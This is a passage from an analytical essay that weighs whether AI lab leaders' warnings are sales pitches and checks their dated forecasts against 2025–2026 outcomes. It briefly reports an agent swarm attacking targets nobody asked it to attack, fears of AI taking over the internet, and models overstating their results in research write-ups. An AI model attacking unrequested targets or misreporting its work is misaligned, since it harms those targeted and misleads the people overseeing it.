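Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Yet he opened the same essay by saying that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Both claims assume that AI will soon be extremely powerful, so a reader who accepts the warning has already accepted much of the sales pitch.

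Richard Seymour made this argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He reasons that a machine that could destroy humanity must also be important enough to deserve a huge share of society's resources, and that the danger gives conscientious people a reason to build it before someone worse does. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and to Evan Hubinger, who still worked there and agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Seymour does not doubt that both men believe what they say. He objects to how such warnings benefit the industry, which they could do whether or not the people making them are sincere.

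Seymour also argues, less persuasively, that the danger is a fantasy because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. But a system can do harm without having goals. A badly wired thermostat can start a house fire, and the agents Amodei described carried out their attacks whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

The warnings may not work as advertising, either. The newsletter Noahpinion compares the labs to a door-to-door salesman who says there is a 2 to 25 per cent chance that his microwaves will wipe out humanity. Most people would turn him away. An investor might react differently, since a small share of a company that transforms the economy could be worth a fortune. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, agrees with Seymour on this. But a warning that impresses investors may also frighten customers or prompt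 governments to regulate, and nobody can tell from the wording which effect will be larger.

Alexander (2026) replied to the critics in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He distinguishes several versions of the charge: that the companies talk about danger to advertise how powerful their AI is, that they want to distract people from present harms, and that they want rules only large companies can meet. He says all of them are clearly false and offers two main kinds of evidence.

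The first is that people outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Alexander says that most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. His fellow pioneer Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried, so owning part of an AI company does not reliably lead people to warn of catastrophe.

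Alexander also shows that Amodei was worried about AI before he had anything to sell. A transcript from October 2013 records him debating strategy on AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject. At the time, Amodei did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. His 2026 call for coordination expresses much the same idea.

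This is strong evidence against the claim that Amodei invented the danger to raise money. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the same case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, calling the story of a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", according to the record on openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But the evidence does not refute Seymour's argument. Seymour had already granted that the people he named were sincere, and a sincere warning can still help a company sell.

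Alexander's evidence also gives little support to the optimistic forecasts. Amodei's words from 2013 show that he already took AI risk seriously, but not that he expected AI to cure most diseases within a decade. There is less evidence of early optimism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. This is plausible for a former biologist, but he wrote it in November 2026, after Anthropic had filed to go public. Altman's essay about abundance dates from 2021, when he already ran OpenAI. Many independent researchers share Amodei's fears, but several of the medical scientists who have responded to his timeline for curing disease reject it.

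### What would separate motive from belief

A sincere believer in AI would behave much like a salesman. Someone who thinks that enough computing power could cure cancer has an excellent reason to raise billions of dollars and to write essays that help raise it. Investors also tend to back founders who are sincere and persuasive. An observer would need to find cases where acting on the belief meant giving up profit to tell a believer from a salesman.

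Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. A company in the lead loses little if its competitors agree to slow down too. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require companies to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

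His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first alone, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Limits on the pace of progress would wait until other companies, and eventually other countries, agreed to them. A self-interested leader might design the plan this way, but so might a sincere one who feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone more reckless. Karpf reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, which makes it less likely that the plan mainly serves Anthropic at their expense, though all three could gain from rules that kept newcomers out. Better evidence of sincerity would be a case in which Anthropic held back a profitable model while its rivals kept going.

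Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, about six weeks after the essay. According to Fortune's report on its share structure, each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge weakens the idea that they warn about AI to get rich, although the 20% they keep could still make them rich. It doesn't reduce the company's need for capital or the founders' power. They will keep a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than choosing a majority of the board.

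The filing also makes some of Anthropic's statements legally riskier. In the United States, a company can be liable for material errors in the documents it files to sell shares, so a forecast in those documents is better evidence of what its leaders believe than a forecast on a personal website. A warning in the same documents is weaker evidence than a forecast, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

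In his September essay for the general public, Amodei wrote that AI "could" cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. In his November video for investors, he gave much the same timeline with less hedging. This difference is better evidence for the fundraising reading than the dates of the 2024 essays, though some of it may be because a video has less room for qualifications. It suggests that he adjusted the pitch for his audience, but he may well believe the forecast.

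Hassabis's lab, DeepMind, needs no funding rounds, so if the rounds were the main cause of grand claims, he should make fewer of them. Yet in a 2025 interview that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes, he said AGI could cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy, after which people would "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". Amodei had left space travel out of his own essay because it sounded like science fiction. Forecasts from DeepMind's founders also go back to at least 2011, when Shane Legg gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2028.

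Hassabis's record suggests that a lab leader can make these claims without trying to raise money. But Alphabet, which owns his lab, has an interest in public confidence beyond its own shares and products. Google has invested in Anthropic, as Pérez-Urbina mentions, so Alphabet also stands to profit when people believe Amodei.

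## Dated forecasts and what happened, 2025 to December 2026

Anyone can check a lab leader's short-term forecast against what happened, whatever his reasons for making it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis made more such forecasts from 2025 on, and by 2026 they were citing results as well as trends.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made the most easily checked forecast on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said AI would write 90% of code in "three to six months" and might write "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He said programmers would still decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure, until AI learned to do those things too.

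The deadline for his 90% forecast passed in September 2025. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production.

Amodei had not said whose code he meant, and the most charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the company-wide share at more like 50% of merged code, meaning code accepted into the shared codebase. Redwood advises readers not to put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements on such questions and to wait for precise figures in official documents.

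In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the official figure as more than 80% of merged code as of May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Amodei was therefore wrong about the date, but anyone who had expected the share to stay small was much further off. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post marking the forecast's first anniversary, reaches a similar verdict. The blogger had expected the forecast to look laughable, but decided that Amodei's remarks were mainly "too facile".

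Amodei thinks people underestimate AI because they are bad at judging exponential growth. In a mid-2025 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that if something doubles every six months, it looks only one-sixteenth of the way there two years before it happens. That is correct, since two years contain four doublings. But growth that is about to level off can look the same at that stage, so the argument works only if there is already reason to think the doubling will continue. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is small for a ten-year forecast but very large for one of three to six months.

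### Dates for AGI

In June 2025, Altman made more specific forecasts in "The Gentle Singularity" than he had in "The Intelligence Age". He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that agents able to do real cognitive work had already arrived. Systems that could figure out "novel insights" would "likely" arrive in 2026, he wrote, and robots that could do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build their own successors. He later said he expected OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

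Hassabis predicted a shorter wait for AGI in October 2026 than in January 2025, but much of the difference is time that had already passed. In January 2025 he said AGI was "probably three to five years away", which meant 2028 to 2030. In May 2026 he still broadly expected it around 2030, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) quotes him repeating three to five years in June, with an error of no more than a year. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that by October he was saying two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, and "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

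Hassabis's October forecast for AGI runs from late 2028 to late 2029. The late end is about 20 months earlier than in his June forecast. Compared with his January 2025 forecast, the early end is nine months later and the late end three months earlier. His forecast had changed more before January 2025, since in 2024 he gave only a 50% chance of AGI by 2034.

Hassabis has also proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is demanding, since a system that failed it might still match most people at everything they do.

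Demis Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms, such as the "foothills of the singularity", to get governments and economists to prepare. He may also have had financial reasons for optimism, because he runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026.

At a September 2026 briefing to introduce GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had already reached AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman's remark is poor evidence that anyone's AGI forecast has come true, because he gave no standard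 for judging whether Astra qualified.

Both Altman and Hassabis conceded in 2025 that investors were getting carried away. In August Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI" and that some would get "very burnt". He also told them to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres, according to Nolan (2025), in *Wall Street isn’t worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman is*. Altman's admission was riskier than Hassabis's 2024 remarks about hype, because OpenAI depended on those investors.

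In December Hassabis said parts of the AI industry were "probably in bubbles", and gave the example of start-ups valued at tens of billions of dollars before they had got going. ITPro's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis thinks startups are in the midst of an 'AI bubble'* notes that he thought Google was well placed either way, whereas Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said no company would be immune. Altman and Hassabis both stood by their forecasts. Altman compared AI to the internet in the 1990s, when investors lost fortunes on a technology that did change the world.

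In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence of AI's power had become "undeniable". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed banks and governments. He thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. That fits his March 2025 forecast, when he was 70% to 80% confident that it would arrive in two to four years. But it is later than early 2027, which Redwood gives as Anthropic's expectation in 2025, and Amodei did not mention the difference.

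| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | About half of merged code at Anthropic in October 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Partly met |
| Altman, June 2025: systems with "novel insights" likely | 2026 | AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics | Met |
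| Amodei, October 2024: powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" | No firm date | AI meets some of his criteria | Partly met |
| Altman, June 2025: robots "may" do real-world tasks | 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| Altman: an automated AI researcher | 2028 | Open | Not yet due |
| Amodei, March 2025: models at the level of Nobel Prize winners | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open | Not yet due |
| Amodei, June 2026: powerful AI, if scaling continues | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Open | Not yet due |
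| Hassabis, January 2025: AGI | 2028 to 2030 | Open | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, October 2026: AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Open | Not yet due |

### Amodei's criteria for powerful AI

Amodei's 2024 description of powerful AI can be checked in more detail than any of the dates for AGI. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and one of his examples was proving unsolved theorems. AI now proves such theorems. In November 2026 it was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

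On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities that mathematicians calculate from a square table of numbers and whose formulas look almost the same. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the proofs establish that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent.

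On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that does not, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. People had posed all three problems, so solving them does not answer Wolf's objection about asking new questions. Nothing comparable has happened in biology, where Amodei expects the greatest benefits.

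He also wanted a system that could write difficult software from scratch. Jarred Sumner describes something close in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and Claude translated its roughly 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is very fast, but the old program already specified what the new one had to do. Writing software from scratch also requires deciding what it should do.

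The system was supposed to be able to use a computer as a remote worker does. Astra can work directly inside design and office software, and in OpenAI's demonstration it formatted a contract and built a 3D game. The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do such work. It gives them real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 464* that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Most of its work still fell short of a professional's, but the success rate had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

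The system Amodei described would also work alone for days or weeks. METR measures this by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks a model can complete. Anthropic says the figure was about four minutes for its best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. METR then put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests could measure. Sixteen hours is two working days, so AI has reached "days" in software. Anthropic did not expect it to reach "weeks" until 2027.

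The evidence is thinner for the remaining criteria. AI companies have run groups of about a thousand agents on a shared task, but Amodei imagined millions of copies, all much faster than people. He also expected the system to direct robots and laboratory equipment, but outside firms still made and tested Claude's protein designs. This work shows that Claude can do useful design work, but not that it can control a laboratory.

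Anyone who judged AI only by what it could not do early in 2026 would have underestimated its progress that year. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. Leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Scores depend heavily on the setup. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the test's public tasks when it could keep its private reasoning between moves. But the March and November scores being compared both used the standard setup, and such a large rise in eight months is strong evidence for the leaders' claim that people misjudge the pace of AI progress.

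### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The earliest forecast dates for powerful AI and AGI are easier to believe if AI is already accelerating its own development. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

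Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the extra code was worth, though some of his colleagues disagree with him. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a product of coding and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If β was one half and other work stayed the same, eight times as much code gives √8 times the output, or about 2.8 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the figure falls to about 2.

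AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes overall progress only 1.8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code could therefore less than double the pace of progress. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the pace.

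In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant only that AI tools help his engineers, which Hassabis called "soft self-improvement" in May. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements.

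AI does best at research when someone else has chosen the goal and how to score it. Anthropic asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. In another experiment, two researchers spent a week on using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

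Inventing a new method is harder for AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models also struggled to get better at a complex board game through experience. Researchers routinely learn from failed experiments, so these results are evidence against the claim that AI can already replace them. They are weaker evidence about 2028, given how ARC-AGI-3 scores rose within a year.

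### The diffusion argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both of those from diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. Diffusion is slow because companies have to reorganise their work, people have to learn new habits, and hospitals or banks cannot risk frequent mistakes. Factory owners gained little at first by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their factories around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

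Narayanan and Kapoor expect test scores to run far ahead of economic effects, so a new record on a test does little to refute this view. What people produce with AI is better evidence. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI is strongest in software, and a new software product needs no factory or clinical trial. If most of the gain disappears before release even there, gains should take longer to appear in slower industries.

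Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that even if AI made no further progress, today's models would bring major changes as they spread. In its first weeks of use in a security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. But people could not fix them as fast as the model found them, which is the kind of delay Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Altman's view is closer to theirs than his talk of a "takeoff" suggests. He expects people to get used to each new ability quickly, and thinks the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways.

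Amodei's idea of AI as a remote worker suggests a stronger answer, because companies already know how to send work to a contractor and check what comes back, whereas factories had to be rebuilt around the electric motor. If AI could do the whole job, much of the reorganising might be unnecessary. This makes the Remote Labor Index more relevant to diffusion than a mathematics or reasoning test. With AI at 41.3% on the index, a company still needs someone to find and redo the failures, which takes time and money. If AI reached 95%, the company might not need that person, and adoption could be much faster than it was with electricity.

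New drugs would still reach patients slowly in either case. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through regulation, and that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload this system". At that pace, if powerful AI arrived in mid-2027 and designed a perfect drug the same day, patients would get it in 2034 or 2035. He therefore wants regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests.
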